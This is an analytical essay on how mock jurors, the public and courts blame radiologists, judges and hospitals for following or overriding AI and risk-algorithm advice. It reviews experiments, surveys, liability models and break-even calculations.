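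Before reading the case, participants learned that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge "ordinarily used by radiologists under the circumstances", according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). This wording is close to the traditional standard, which judges doctors by customary practice. Few laypeople know how radiologists ordinarily work with AI, and no expert explained it to the participants. They may have guessed that one reading is normal and given the radiologist credit for doing more. If double reading became routine, radiologists might no longer get that credit, and those who read a scan only once could look careless.

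The researchers conclude that reading a scan twice can reduce the penalty for disagreeing with a correct AI. They also expect it to make diagnoses more accurate, because a radiologist who has already formed an opinion should be less prone to anchoring (staying too close to the first information received) and automation bias (relying too readily on a machine). But the experiment did not measure accuracy and, according to Penn State, did not explore why participants judged the radiologist as they did.

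The radiologist in the double-reading version both looked at the scan more often and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so either change could explain the benefit. The researchers acknowledge that it may come from giving an interpretation before using AI. A version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after seeing the flag would show whether the extra reading is enough.

It isn't obvious that a second reading should help the radiologist, since a harsh juror could argue that the radiologist missed the bleed twice. In both versions, the radiologist examined the scan once after the warning, so the double reading was not a more thorough response to it. Participants apparently cared about the total effort, or about hearing that the radiologist had reached the same conclusion independently.

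Carey suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI. That explanation does not fit this experiment, because the radiologist rejected the AI's finding. It might apply to a radiologist who follows an AI that is wrong, but no participant read about one.

Schaffernak found that a diagnostic AI did not lower trust in an eye doctor who assessed the images first, which is some support for the idea that order matters. Patients and mock jurors may both want evidence that the doctor thought about the case without help.

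### The cost of reading twice

Bernstein told AJMC that double reading takes longer but reduces liability when the radiologist misses something. He thinks each practice has to decide whether the protection is worth the time.

The decision is harder because, as AJMC points out, nobody knows whether double reading helps when the AI also misses the abnormality. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's output cannot know whether the AI will flag it, so the practice pays for an independent first reading of every scan. But the experiment shows a benefit only for scans that the AI flags and the radiologist wrongly clears.

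Virtual Radiologic uses a cheaper arrangement, in which a scan needs a second reading only if the radiologist and the AI disagree. Ben Strong, the company's chief medical officer, told Carey that its radiologists read each scan and sign their report before AI plays any part. Software then compares the report with the AI's findings. If they differ, a second radiologist reviews the disagreement and can send the case back for another look, but the original radiologist decides whether to change the report.

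This might protect radiologists as much as the double reading in the experiment did, since they form their opinion first and then reconsider it. It also creates a new risk, because a radiologist who keeps to a wrong report will have dismissed both a warning from the AI and a query from a colleague, and jurors may find the colleague's query harder to ignore. Strong says an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim every seven years, so the question is likely to come up.

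### False alarms

In both of Bernstein's experiments, the patient is harmed because the radiologist failed to report something. Radiologists can also cause harm by reporting something that is not there. If the AI wrongly flags a bleed and the radiologist follows it, a stroke patient may not get a drug that would have prevented a disability. A false alarm for cancer can lead to an unnecessary biopsy. The experiments tested neither situation, so they cannot show whether following a false alarm reduces a radiologist's liability as much as overriding a correct alarm increases it.

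A study of 600 women in Milan comes closest, though it concerns a radiologist who rejected a false alarm. Pesapane and colleagues published an abstract of it in 2026 in the European Society of Radiology's *Research Presentation Session*. The women, who were having mammograms at two hospitals, each imagined receiving a report in which the radiologist found nothing wrong. In some versions, the report also disclosed that an AI had flagged the mammogram. The researchers treated this flag as a false positive.

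| Response | No AI flag | AI flag, no explanation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trust in the radiologist (0–100) | 90.1 | 73.0 |
| Worried | 16.0% | 58.0% |
| Would seek a second opinion | 8.7% | 50.0% |
| Would consider legal action | 38.7% | 60.7% |

The women trusted the radiologist less for disagreeing with the AI, even though the radiologist had made no mistake. Madanay and colleagues similarly found lower ratings for a radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI did. Patients cannot know at the time that the AI is wrong, so it is understandable that they worry about conflicting results and seek a second opinion.

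The figures on legal action are harder to interpret. More than a third of the women said they would consider it even when no AI had contradicted a normal result, and it is unclear what they would have sued about. Some may have imagined that a cancer would be found later. The 22-point rise is more informative than either percentage, but many women who say they would consider a lawsuit might never file one.

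Some of the women who read about the flag also received a short note on how often the AI raises false alarms. Of those given the note, 25.3% were worried, compared with 58.0% of those without it. EMJ's *Patient Trust Drops with Discordant AI Mammography*, a report for health professionals, says the women given the note were also less inclined to consider legal action. Information about false alarms therefore seems to help before any harm has occurred as well as in court, and it is much easier to put in a report than to introduce at a trial.

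### Blame that falls on the hospital

Asking whether the radiologist met the duty of care leaves out the hospital, which bought the AI and decided how to use it. In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how the public judges a hospital when medical care injures a patient. Participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when a doctor had acted alone, and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action.

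Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes a companion study that varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. Either the AI did most of the work under limited oversight, the doctor reviewed the AI's result, or the doctor combined the AI's advice with an independent assessment. Participants held the hospital least responsible when the doctor made an independent assessment.

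That arrangement resembles double reading, while a doctor who reviews the AI's result is more like the radiologist who read the scan once. Double reading may therefore protect the hospital as well as the radiologist, which would give hospitals a reason to pay for the extra time. The comparison is only approximate, because Choi, Kim and colleagues did not study a radiologist who overrides a correct AI.

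Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest association of American doctors, called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. A liability shield could help a radiologist who followed a faulty AI. It would do little for the radiologists who drew the most blame in Bernstein's experiments, because the AI was right in their cases. The disclosure rule might help them more, since their lawyers could show the jury the AI's error rate.

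## Public blame for judges who follow or reject a risk algorithm

The law generally protects American judges from lawsuits over their rulings, so they mostly don't have to worry about juries the way doctors and auditors do. But many of them have to win elections, and newspapers will probably report it if a judge frees someone who then kills a stranger.

Some courts give judges a risk algorithm, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or fail to appear in court. Surden (2019), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argued that judges have an incentive not to override it. If a judge releases a defendant with a high risk score and the defendant commits a crime, the record will show that the judge disregarded a seemingly precise number. A judge who follows the score can point to it as a justification, so "the safer route for the judge is to simply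 adopt the automated recommendation."

The argument predicts an override penalty and a shielding effect. Surden thought the incentive was ethically troubling because a score can look exact when its practical meaning is unclear, and because relying on it shifts accountability from the judge towards a system that a private company usually owns.

### A fatal release

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested these predictions in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. They used a story much like the one in the argument, which they had not read when they designed their study. They also mention a Kentucky bail study whose author suspects that judges expect to share blame with the algorithm, and a school therapist who told *The New Yorker* that liability would make him reluctant to contradict an AI system's suicide warning.

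In the story, a judge sentences a repeat drunk driver to probation. The driver later causes another drunk-driving accident, which kills a pedestrian. In one version the judge decides alone. In the other six, the judge has advice from a computer algorithm, an experienced probation officer, or both. The advice is either probation, which the judge accepts, or imprisonment, which the judge rejects.

Ozer and colleagues combined two samples chosen to represent the American population. The first, from June 2021, had 923 people after more than a third of participants were excluded by attention checks, and the second had 1,842. Participants rated how much blame the judge deserved, from 1 ("none at all") to 10 ("a great deal").

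Observers blamed the judge more for following the algorithm than for deciding alone, by about 9% of the length of the scale, or 0.8 points. They also blamed the judge more for overriding the algorithm, by about 6%. So there was a small override penalty and a negative shielding effect, meaning that following the algorithm increased blame instead of reducing it.

Overriding the algorithm drew 3 points less blame than following it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reported effect sizes imply that ratings had a standard deviation of about 32% of the scale, so the margin of error for this difference is roughly 5 points. Overriding might therefore draw anywhere from 8 points less blame than following to 2 points more, and even 2 points more would be a weak reason for a judge to follow an algorithm.

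Whether advice increased blame is less certain. All six advised judges drew more blame than the one judge who decided alone, but Ozer and colleagues acknowledge that the stories with and without advice differed somewhat in their wording. If the wording of the no-advice story made that judge sound less culpable, it would inflate the penalty for overriding advice and hide some of the shielding from following it. It would not affect the comparison between following and overriding, which is the one that matters to a judge who already has a risk score.

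Participants were also about equally likely to say they would vote for the judge in every version, despite the differences in blame. An elected judge might care more about this result than about the blame ratings, but an opponent in a real campaign could repeatedly remind voters of the risk score.

In every version of the story, the judge releases the driver. Ozer and colleagues could not write a matching story about a defendant jailed unnecessarily, because nobody can observe what an imprisoned defendant would have done on probation. Real judges face the same imbalance. A judge who wants only to avoid blame should imprison the driver whatever the algorithm recommends, since wrongly imprisoning a driver doesn't lead to a pedestrian's death or a headline. The advice to "adopt the automated recommendation" therefore protects judges from blame when the recommendation is prison, but gives them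 little protection when it is probation. Ozer and colleagues warn that algorithms will not be a shortcut to reducing mass incarceration in the United States.

### Advice from a probation officer

The versions with a probation officer show whether participants were reacting to the algorithm or to advice in general. If they disliked judges who let a computer decide, they should have blamed judges more for following the algorithm than for following the officer. If they thought ignoring a computer's warning was especially hard to excuse, they should have blamed judges more for overriding the algorithm than for overriding the officer.

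Blame did not differ significantly with the source of the advice, and the increases over a judge who decided alone were all between about 5% and 9% of the scale. Ozer and colleagues had expected agreeing with both advisers to protect the judge best. That judge had the smallest increase, at 5.3% of the scale, but still drew more blame than a judge who had no advice.

The argument about risk scores assumes that a number in the record matters in a way that other advice doesn't. These results suggest that a probation officer's written recommendation would have much the same effect. They could hide a modest difference between the two kinds of advice, but they are hard to attribute to a general aversion to algorithms. By contrast, students in the 2013 experiment by Shaffer and colleagues rated a doctor as less competent for consulting a computer but not for consulting a human expert.

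### Trust in experts and the duty to decide

In March 2022, Ozer and colleagues ran a second experiment to explain the results of their first. They kept only the conditions in which the judge decided alone, followed the algorithm or overrode it. Of the 3,656 participants, 1,423 passed the attention check. This strict check removed about 60% of the sample, and those who remained may read more carefully than most voters.

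Both advised judges again received slightly more blame than the unadvised one, but this time the differences were not statistically significant. The difference between the judge who followed the algorithm and the one who overrode it was not significant either.

The near-zero average hid differences among participants, who had also rated their trust in seven types of experts. When the judge overrode the algorithm, the most trusting participants assigned about 33% more blame than the least trusting. Trust made almost no difference when the judge decided alone, and only a slight, nonsignificant difference when the judge followed the algorithm.

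This makes sense if people treat the algorithm as one more expert. Someone who respects experts will think the judge ignored good advice, while someone who distrusts them may think the judge was right to ignore it, even after the pedestrian's death. Ozer and colleagues add that overriding drew more blame than deciding alone only among the most trusting participants, a minority of the sample. That is hard to reconcile with their average result. If overriding slightly increased blame on average, and blame rose steadily with trust, then people with average trust should also have blamed the overriding judge a little more. The finding that blame rises with trust is probably more reliable than the estimate of how much trust is needed before overriding draws extra blame.

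A second possible explanation was that people think a judge who has advice ought to be more accurate. Participants who expected more accuracy did assign more blame. But following the algorithm did not raise those expectations, and overriding it lowered them.

The third explanation was that a judge who defers to an algorithm neglects part of the job. Participants said how much the decision reflected the judge's own evaluation and how much it should have. Those who read about a judge who followed the algorithm were more likely to say that the judge should have relied more on their own judgment, and people who said this assigned more blame. In written comments, participants often said that judges should think for themselves, and one explained that "they hold the office."

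Ozer and colleagues estimated how much of the effect passed through this belief by multiplying two numbers:

- the effect of following the algorithm on the belief that the judge should have relied more on their own judgment
- the effect of that belief on blame

The product was 1.7% of the blame scale, reported as about 66% of the total effect of following the algorithm. This implies that the total effect was only about 2.6% of the scale, and it was not significantly different from zero.

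The second number also has a problem, because the researchers randomly assigned the story but not the belief. Someone already angry at the judge may agree that the judge should have thought harder, in which case blame produces the belief rather than the reverse. Ozer and colleagues say that the result is not especially robust. A better test would vary how the judge used the score, for example by having one judge study the file before looking at the score and another sign whatever the algorithm recommended.

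### Why the judge's results differ from the radiologist's

Mock jurors in Michael Bernstein's 2025 experiment were much more likely to find against a radiologist who overrode a correct AI than against one who agreed with a wrong AI. Participants in the probation experiments saw little difference between a judge who overrode a correct algorithm and one who followed a wrong algorithm. All of these experiments used American adults, described a grave injury, and included a condition in which the professional had no algorithmic aid.

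Observers gave a yes-or-no verdict on the radiologist but rated the judge on a scale. A small change in opinion can change many people's verdicts, so the two sets of results may be more alike than they look.

A rough way to check this is to assume that opinions of the radiologist follow a bell curve and that people side with the patient when their opinion is bad enough. The share who side with the patient in each version then shows how far the average opinion moved between versions, in standard deviations. For radiology, the table gives the average of the brain bleed and lung cancer cases, without the versions that stated an error rate. For probation, it gives the first of the two experiments.

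| Effect on blame, in standard deviations | Radiologist | Judge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Override penalty | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Shielding effect | 0.10 | −0.28 |
| Overriding minus following | 0.53 | −0.09 |

The override penalties are closer than the raw results suggest. Chance could account for the difference between 0.43 and 0.19, although the judge's penalty shrank in the second experiment. The gap between overriding and following was about half a standard deviation for the radiologist and close to zero for the judge, a difference too large for chance to explain well. The type of question cannot easily explain it either, because Pezzo and Pezzo used ratings of fault in 2006 and found that following an aid did protect a doctor.

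The victim's relationship to the professional may affect blame, but a third-party victim cannot be enough to remove the penalty for overriding an algorithm. A radiologist's mistake injures the radiologist's own patient, whereas the judge had no relationship with the pedestrian, who was killed by a drunk driver. People who direct most of their anger at the driver may not care much about what advice the judge received. But investors who lose money after a failed audit are usually not the auditor's clients either, and someone else has often committed the fraud or made the error. Jurors in the 2002 study by Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton still held auditors more responsible when they overrode a reliable aid.

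The kind of advice may matter more. An AI that flags a brain bleed detects something already on the scan, while a risk algorithm forecasts what someone will do. Many repeat drunk drivers with the same score would have completed probation without killing anyone, so a judge who overrides the algorithm has not overlooked an existing fact. In the story, computer scientists and criminal justice experts developed the algorithm, but the reported summaries of the story's seven versions give no accuracy figure. People who doubt that anyone can predict crime could reasonably treat the algorithm's warning as weak evidence, as Lowe and colleagues' jurors did with an unreliable aid.

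This helps explain a small override penalty, but the idea of a duty to decide better explains why following gave no protection. People may accept that a radiologist shares the work of finding a bleed with a machine but still expect a judge to weigh a person's liberty personally. The professions may differ less than this suggests, though. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, an interview study, patients consistently said that medical decisions should remain a physician's responsibility, with AI only as a supporting tool. And double reading helped Bernstein's radiologist, perhaps because it showed independent thought.

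The most plausible account combines the last two explanations, that people do not think a judge who overrides a risk score has ignored a fact, and that they expect judges to do more than repeat the score. This is a guess, because no experiment has asked the same participants about both a doctor and a judge who received comparable advice.

### Whether blaming the machine helps the person

Following bad advice could protect a professional if observers shifted some of the blame to the adviser. In the probation experiment, participants blamed the algorithm when it had recommended release, but this did not reduce their blame for the judge. They rated each actor separately, so they could blame the algorithm more without blaming the judge less.

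People seem willing to blame an algorithm about as much as a human adviser. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) showed 200 Americans eight bail decisions each, adapted from the cases of real defendants in Florida. An AI program advised the judge in half of the cases, and another human judge did in the other half. The judge always followed the advice, which the researchers took from COMPAS, a commercial risk algorithm.

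Participants considered human and algorithmic advisers about equally blameworthy, responsible for causing what happened, and liable to compensate those harmed. But they considered human advisers more skilled, more in charge and more obliged to see that the job was done properly. Of all the responsibilities, they endorsed most strongly that both kinds of adviser should justify their advice.

Lima and colleagues did not ask participants about the judge who took the advice, so their experiment cannot show whether blaming the adviser reduces blame for the judge. It does support the finding that a computer is no better a scapegoat than a colleague. However, participants blamed neither adviser much, and each participant saw both kinds of adviser, which may have encouraged them to judge the two consistently.

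A more recent experiment found that the human's perceived responsibility does fall. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 adults aged 18 to 35 one of three accounts of a legal decision that was inappropriate because mitigating information had been given too little weight. A human reviewer approved the outcome in each account, but the AI's share of the work differed. Participants rated the responsibility of the reviewer and the AI from 1 to 7.

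| What the AI did | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility |
|---|---:|---:|
| Found and organized documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommended a decision that the reviewer could revise or reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The responsibility attributed to the reviewer fell by more than one standard deviation from the first account to the second. The effects for the judge were far smaller and in the opposite direction.

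The reviewer who did least was held least responsible, which also seems to contradict the idea of abdication. Participants also assigned the reviewer less responsibility if they saw the decision as less the reviewer's own. In the probation experiment, however, participants assigned more blame when they thought the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgment.

Both results could be right if people distinguish between having little authority and having authority but not using it. The judge had full power over the sentence and chose to follow the algorithm. The reviewer in the third account had a narrow job, and whoever designed the procedure had given most of the analysis to the AI. It would be odd to accuse that reviewer of giving up a decision they were barely allowed to make.

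Liu and Li cannot confirm this because they varied the AI's work, the reviewer's authority and the reviewer's chances to intervene all at once. They also warn that the accounts told participants how much control the reviewer had, so some may have just repeated what they read. The participants were all young adults from a single city. Even the lowest-rated reviewer scored 3.87, near the middle of the scale, so participants were far from exonerating any of the reviewers.

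An experiment on AI and crime gives some support to the emphasis on who made the harmful choice. In one part of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI tells a person to make money, and the person independently decides to hack into banks. Participants placed more blame on whoever did the hacking, including when the roles were reversed and the AI did it. Vague instructions from a machine apparently do little to excuse the person who acts on them. A recommendation to grant probation is much more specific, but the judge still chooses whether to accept it.

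The kind of wrongdoing may matter too. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a summary of a talk, reports that people seem less responsible for racial bias when they use AI input. Bias raises questions about motive, and a user who followed a program may look less prejudiced than one who reached the same result alone. A judge who releases a dangerous driver is not suspected of prejudice, so following an algorithm would not reduce blame in this way.

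### What happens to the machine's share

Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes research in which participants judged a driver who used either an AI assistant or a navigation instrument without AI. Participants held the AI assistant partly responsible for successes and failures, even though they agreed that it was only a tool.

People differ over who should take on the tool's share of fault when they cannot assign fault to the tool. Three of the mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* initially divided fault the same way in a case about a leaked manuscript, giving 15% to the AI. Their divisions differed once they could no longer assign fault to the AI.

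| | Victim | Company that deployed the AI | User | AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror assigned the AI's share of fault to the company. The second divided it among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, which still raised the user's share by 6 points. The third assigned little of it to the company and the rest to the victim and the user.

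The user's share rose by more than a trivial amount in 48 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault. Much of this increase was rescaling, as with the second juror, but in 27% of cases the user or the victim received a larger share than rescaling would produce. None of the stories involved a professional taking advice, and blame shifts more easily when people must divide it into percentages than when they rate each party separately.

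A legal argument supports the first juror's approach. An employer is generally liable for an employee's entire share of fault, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* suggests that a company could be liable for its AI in the same way. Another possibility is strict product liability, which makes the supplier of a defective product pay without proof of negligence. The European Union is applying it to AI products released from December 9, 2026, but no American jurisdiction has enacted such a rule for AI.

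### Makers, hospitals and the person in charge

In surveys on medical AI, respondents say who should be held responsible for errors in general, without judging a particular case. In one survey published in 2021, 66.0% of the public and 57.3% of physicians said the physician should be held responsible when an error occurs during care delivered with AI. Physicians were more likely than the public to hold the vendor (43.8% vs. 32.9%) and the healthcare organization (29.2% vs. 22.6%) liable.

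These percentages add up to more than 100, which means many respondents wanted more than one party held liable. This is consistent with the probation experiment, where participants rated the judge and the algorithm separately and blaming the algorithm did not reduce the judge's blame. The physicians have an interest in sharing liability with others, but they also know better than most patients how little influence they have over the software their hospital buys.

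*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review, found no clear consensus among other surveys about how to divide liability. A study in Oman favored sharing liability between physicians and manufacturers, while an international survey placed the main responsibility on the physicians who use the tools. The review found very little research on the legal questions, and only 3% of its studies mentioned malpractice. German physicians in those studies expected AI to protect them from liability, for example by improving the documentation of their decisions.

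A survey about who should be responsible in general cannot show how much blame a particular doctor would get for following or overriding the AI, and it may even understate the pressure on the doctor. The patients interviewed about prostate cancer diagnosis wanted one identifiable person to be accountable, and a physician is easier to identify than a team of programmers. The physicians in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* accepted that responsibility but pointed out that they do not control how the systems are designed or how they work. One said it would be better if developers shared the responsibility, but did not expect them to.

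## What these judgments imply for a doctor deciding whether to override

Blame ratings and mock verdicts concern patients who have already come to harm. A doctor who disagrees with a decision aid has to choose earlier, when nobody knows which of them is right. A doctor who cared only about lawsuits would choose whichever option had the lower expected liability:

expected liability = chance of harm × chance of liability given harm × damages

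The mock jurors in these experiments read about a patient who had already been injured and sued. Their verdicts therefore can't be used to estimate how often following or overriding the advice injures patients, how many injured patients sue, or how much a court would award.

The chance of harming a patient can easily outweigh any extra blame for overriding. Suppose that when an aid and a doctor disagree, the aid is right nine times in ten. Overriding it every time would harm nine patients for every one harmed by following it. No experiment has found a penalty for overriding anywhere near large enough to matter next to that difference.

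### The break-even point

Let q be the chance, in the doctor's opinion, that the aid is right about this patient. Assume that a wrong decision always causes harm and that the damages, D, are the same either way. Bernstein's brain bleed experiment supplies the chance of losing in court, which was 72.9% after a wrong override and 50.0% after a wrong agreement. The expected liability is then:

- for overriding, q × 0.729 × D
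- for following, (1 − q) × 0.500 × D

Overriding carries less expected liability than following only if q, the probability that the aid is right, is below 0.5/1.229, or about 0.41. A doctor who thinks the aid is 55% likely to be wrong has a q of 0.45, so the expected liability is 0.33D for overriding and 0.28D for following. If this doctor cared only about liability, they would follow advice they thought was probably wrong.

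If both mistakes do equal harm, a doctor who cared only about the patient would switch at 0.5. The fear of a lawsuit would therefore change the decision only in close calls, when q is between 0.41 and 0.5.

The calculation is only an illustration, because it combines percentages from two situations that no radiologist faces at once. The 72.9% comes from a story in which the AI flagged a bleed, and the 50.0% from one in which it found nothing. A radiologist who wrongly follows a flag raises a false alarm, which Bernstein's experiments did not test. Even if both percentages applied to the same situation, with samples of this size the break-even point could be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.46.

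Damages also differ in practice. If they are ten times as high for a missed cancer as for an unnecessary follow-up, the break-even point falls to about a 6% chance of cancer, and the doctor would act on a flag that was almost certainly false. Much of that caution is justified, since a patient for whom a miss is ten times as harmful should want a follow-up whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 9%. Fear of liability adds the cases between 6% and 9%. Bernstein told Bettelheim that the result could be more "defensive medicine", in which doctors order extra scans and exams that raise costs and make patients anxious.

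When Bernstein's participants learned the AI's error rates, the share siding with the patient in the bleed case fell to 48.8% after a wrong override and 34.0% after a wrong agreement. Both figures fell by about a third, so the formula's break-even point stays at 0.41. Disclosing error rates might therefore reduce doctors' legal risk whichever choice they make, without changing which choice is less risky.

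The American Medical Association wants a liability shield for physicians who use an AI product as intended, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (2026). Suppose a shield halved the chance of losing after following wrong advice, to 25%, but did nothing for a doctor who overrode correct advice. The break-even point, the probability that the advice is correct below which overriding carries less liability risk, would fall to about 0.26. With complete immunity for following, it would fall to zero, and a doctor who cared only about liability would never override. The association reasonably objects to doctors paying for other people's software errors, but a shield that covers only those who follow the software would give doctors a stronger reason to follow it even when they think it is wrong.

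### Following an aid and avoiding one

All this assumes the doctor already has the advice. A doctor deciding whether to have the aid should compare having it with working alone, and the incentive can then be quite different.

In the bleed case, verdicts were clearly harsher on doctors who overrode the AI, but not clearly more lenient toward doctors who agreed with it. The AI therefore seems to leave doctors worse off once a case reaches a verdict, but an AI that catches bleeds also prevents some of the injuries that lead to lawsuits.

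A doctor can have good reason to welcome an AI aid despite a large override penalty. Suppose a radiologist working alone would miss ten bleeds, and every patient with a missed bleed sues. At the 56.3% chance of losing without AI, the radiologist can expect to lose 5.6 cases. If an AI flags seven of the ten, the three that both miss produce 1.5 expected losses, and each correct flag the radiologist dismisses adds 0.73. The radiologist would have to dismiss six of the seven flags before the AI increased the expected number of losses. The figures for misses and flags are invented, and the example leaves out false alarms and any bleeds the radiologist would have reported if the AI had not cleared the scan.

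Doctors may think it safer to avoid consulting an AI aid. A warning they dismiss stays in the record, whereas no one notices an injury that the AI prevented. The 2021 experiments by Pezzo and colleagues also found no penalty for not consulting an aid.

### When a doctor would choose to consult an AI

Dai and Singh, in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, built a mathematical model of this choice. For each patient, a doctor picks a standard or a nonstandard treatment. One of them is right, and the other causes harm. The doctor begins with an estimate, α, of the chance that the standard treatment is right, and can then consult an AI that recommends the right treatment with probability ρ. If the AI recommends the standard treatment, the doctor's estimate rises to:

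αρ / (αρ + (1 − α)(1 − ρ))

With α at 30% and an AI that is right 80% of the time, for example, the estimate rises to 63%.

The doctor cares about the patient but also about money and lawsuits. Consulting the AI earns the doctor a fee but has a downside for the patient, such as a loss of privacy. As in the legal analysis by Price and colleagues, the doctor risks liability only for nonstandard treatment that causes harm. The AI's advice then becomes evidence, raising the doctor's expected liability by an amount L if the AI recommended the standard treatment and lowering it by L if the AI recommended the nonstandard one.

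Dai and Singh found that a doctor may consult the AI when nearly certain and avoid it when somewhat less certain, although one would expect doctors to consult it when they are unsure.

A doctor who is almost sure that the nonstandard treatment is right will give it whatever the AI recommends, so the doctor consults the AI only to earn the fee. If the treatment turns out to be wrong, the AI will probably have recommended the standard one, and the patient's lawyer can use that as evidence. The expected cost of this evidence is α(2ρ − 1)L, because harm occurs with probability α, and the AI's advice then adds L to the doctor's liability with probability ρ and subtracts L with probability 1 − ρ. When α is tiny, the fee exceeds this cost. As α grows, the cost rises above the fee and the doctor stops consulting. When α is larger still, the doctor is unsure enough to want the AI's help in choosing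 the treatment.

To illustrate the pattern with invented figures, in thousands of dollars, suppose the right treatment is worth 1,000 more to the patient than the wrong one, the fee is 4, and the patient's cost is 1. Harmful nonstandard treatment carries an expected liability of 200 without AI, and L is 100. The doctor earns the same from both treatments and weighs their own finances and the patient's welfare equally.

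| What the doctor does | Value of α if the AI is right 80% of the time | Value of α if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Consults the AI but gives nonstandard treatment regardless | Below 5.0% | Below 3.8% |
| Gives nonstandard treatment without consulting the AI | 5.0–16.7% | 3.8–8.2% |
| Consults the AI and follows it | 16.7–78.4% | 8.2–89.1% |
| Consults the AI but gives standard treatment regardless | Above 78.4% | Above 89.1% |

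Dai and Singh also find that doctors may use a better AI less for some patients, though only some, because when a doctor turns out to be wrong, the better AI is more likely to have contradicted them. In the example, a doctor with α at 4.5% would consult the less accurate AI but not the more accurate one. But the range in which the doctor avoids the AI shrinks from about 12 percentage points to 4 as the AI improves.

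Avoiding the AI doesn't necessarily hurt patients, either. A doctor who cared only about patients would consult the less accurate AI only when α was between 20.1% and 79.9%. The doctor in the table avoids it only for patients outside that range, who would have gained nothing from it. But in the model, patients can lose out when nonstandard treatment pays the doctor either very little extra or a lot extra. If it pays little extra, the doctor may give the standard treatment without consulting the AI, in case it recommends something riskier. If it pays a lot extra, the doctor may give the nonstandard treatment without consulting the AI, in case it recommends against it.

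In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns*, Dai attributes the odd pattern largely to worries about lawsuits. The doctor avoids the AI because of those worries, but a doctor who has already decided would consult it for the fee. The pattern appears only when the fee is worth slightly more to the doctor than the patient's cost. If the fee is worth less, the doctor consults the AI only when unsure, or never. If it is worth much more, the doctor consults the AI for every patient. The model therefore fits an AI that doctors choose to order and bill for better than one that a hospital runs automatically on every scan.

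Dai and Singh also considered an insurer that pays the fee only when the doctor follows the AI. This reduces pointless consultations, but it gives the doctor a financial reason, as well as a legal one, to follow its advice.

The last comparison is with a legal rule that makes the AI's recommendation the standard of care, so doctors are liable for harm if they depart from it and immune if they follow it. Under this rule, doctors would no longer have a reason to give standard treatment without consulting the AI, but some would consult it for patients who did not need it. Neither rule was better for every patient, and neither matches the judgments of the American participants in the chemotherapy experiments, who gave doctors some credit for following the AI and some for giving standard care.

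### Whether a better machine creates a duty to defer

In *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019) predict that American law will require diagnostic software once it is demonstrably better than doctors. Hospitals and doctors who did not use it would fall below the standard of care. A doctor who overrode it would be taking "a terrible malpractice risk" as long as the machine was much more likely to be right.

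For a single patient, that pressure may do good, since following the better diagnostician usually prevents harm. Froomkin and colleagues worry about the effects of every doctor deferring to the software. Hospitals would need fewer specialists, so fewer doctors would train in the field. The data used to improve the software would increasingly come from patients the software had diagnosed. If it consistently misdiagnosed certain symptoms, doctors would keep giving the wrong treatment, and there might be no record of a better one working.

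Froomkin and colleagues propose that the standard of care should require meaningful participation by a human doctor. They accept that this would be expensive, because hospitals would pay for the machine without saving on doctors. Participation would also achieve little if doctors were too afraid of lawsuits to disagree with the machine, so Froomkin and colleagues want further rules to protect human judgment in individual cases. But some of the overrides these rules protect will harm patients whom the machine would have diagnosed correctly.

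Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that under English law an AI's better average record does not by itself oblige a doctor to defer to it. Under the test from the 1957 case *Bolam*, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. Under a 1997 case, *Bolitho*, that opinion must also have a logical basis. A court can therefore reject an outdated custom, but it has to ask whether the doctor's decision was reasonable, which the AI's success rate does not settle.

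Berz argues that doctors have a duty to use or rely on an AI only when health institutions have endorsed it and doctors have enough information to judge it. Doctors need to know how well the tool performs before they adopt it, and they need help interpreting each result afterwards, partly because good overall figures can hide serious failures in a minority of patients.

Suppose a doctor and an AI each choose between two possible diagnoses for every patient, and that 90% of patients belong to one group and 10% to another. The doctor is right 80% of the time in both groups. The AI is right 95% of the time in the large group but only 45% of the time in the small one, which makes it right 90% of the time overall. If their errors are independent within each group, the AI is right in 69% of all their disagreements, but in 83% of those in the large group and only 17% of those in the small one.

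A doctor who knows only the overall figures should follow the AI every time, but one who also knows how it performs in each group should override it for patients in the small group. With q at 17%, overriding is also the better choice under the break-even formula. Better information would therefore bring the doctor's legal interests much closer to the patient's, provided that a court hears the same information.

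Doctors would still have to explain their decisions. English courts often rely on official clinical guidelines, and Berz notes that a doctor who departs from established protocols without explanation may be found negligent. Courts could come to give similar weight to an AI that a hospital has formally endorsed. Berz also argues that courts may draw unfavorable conclusions about a party that fails to keep or disclose information it controlled about the AI. That would give hospitals a reason to record what the system recommended and why.

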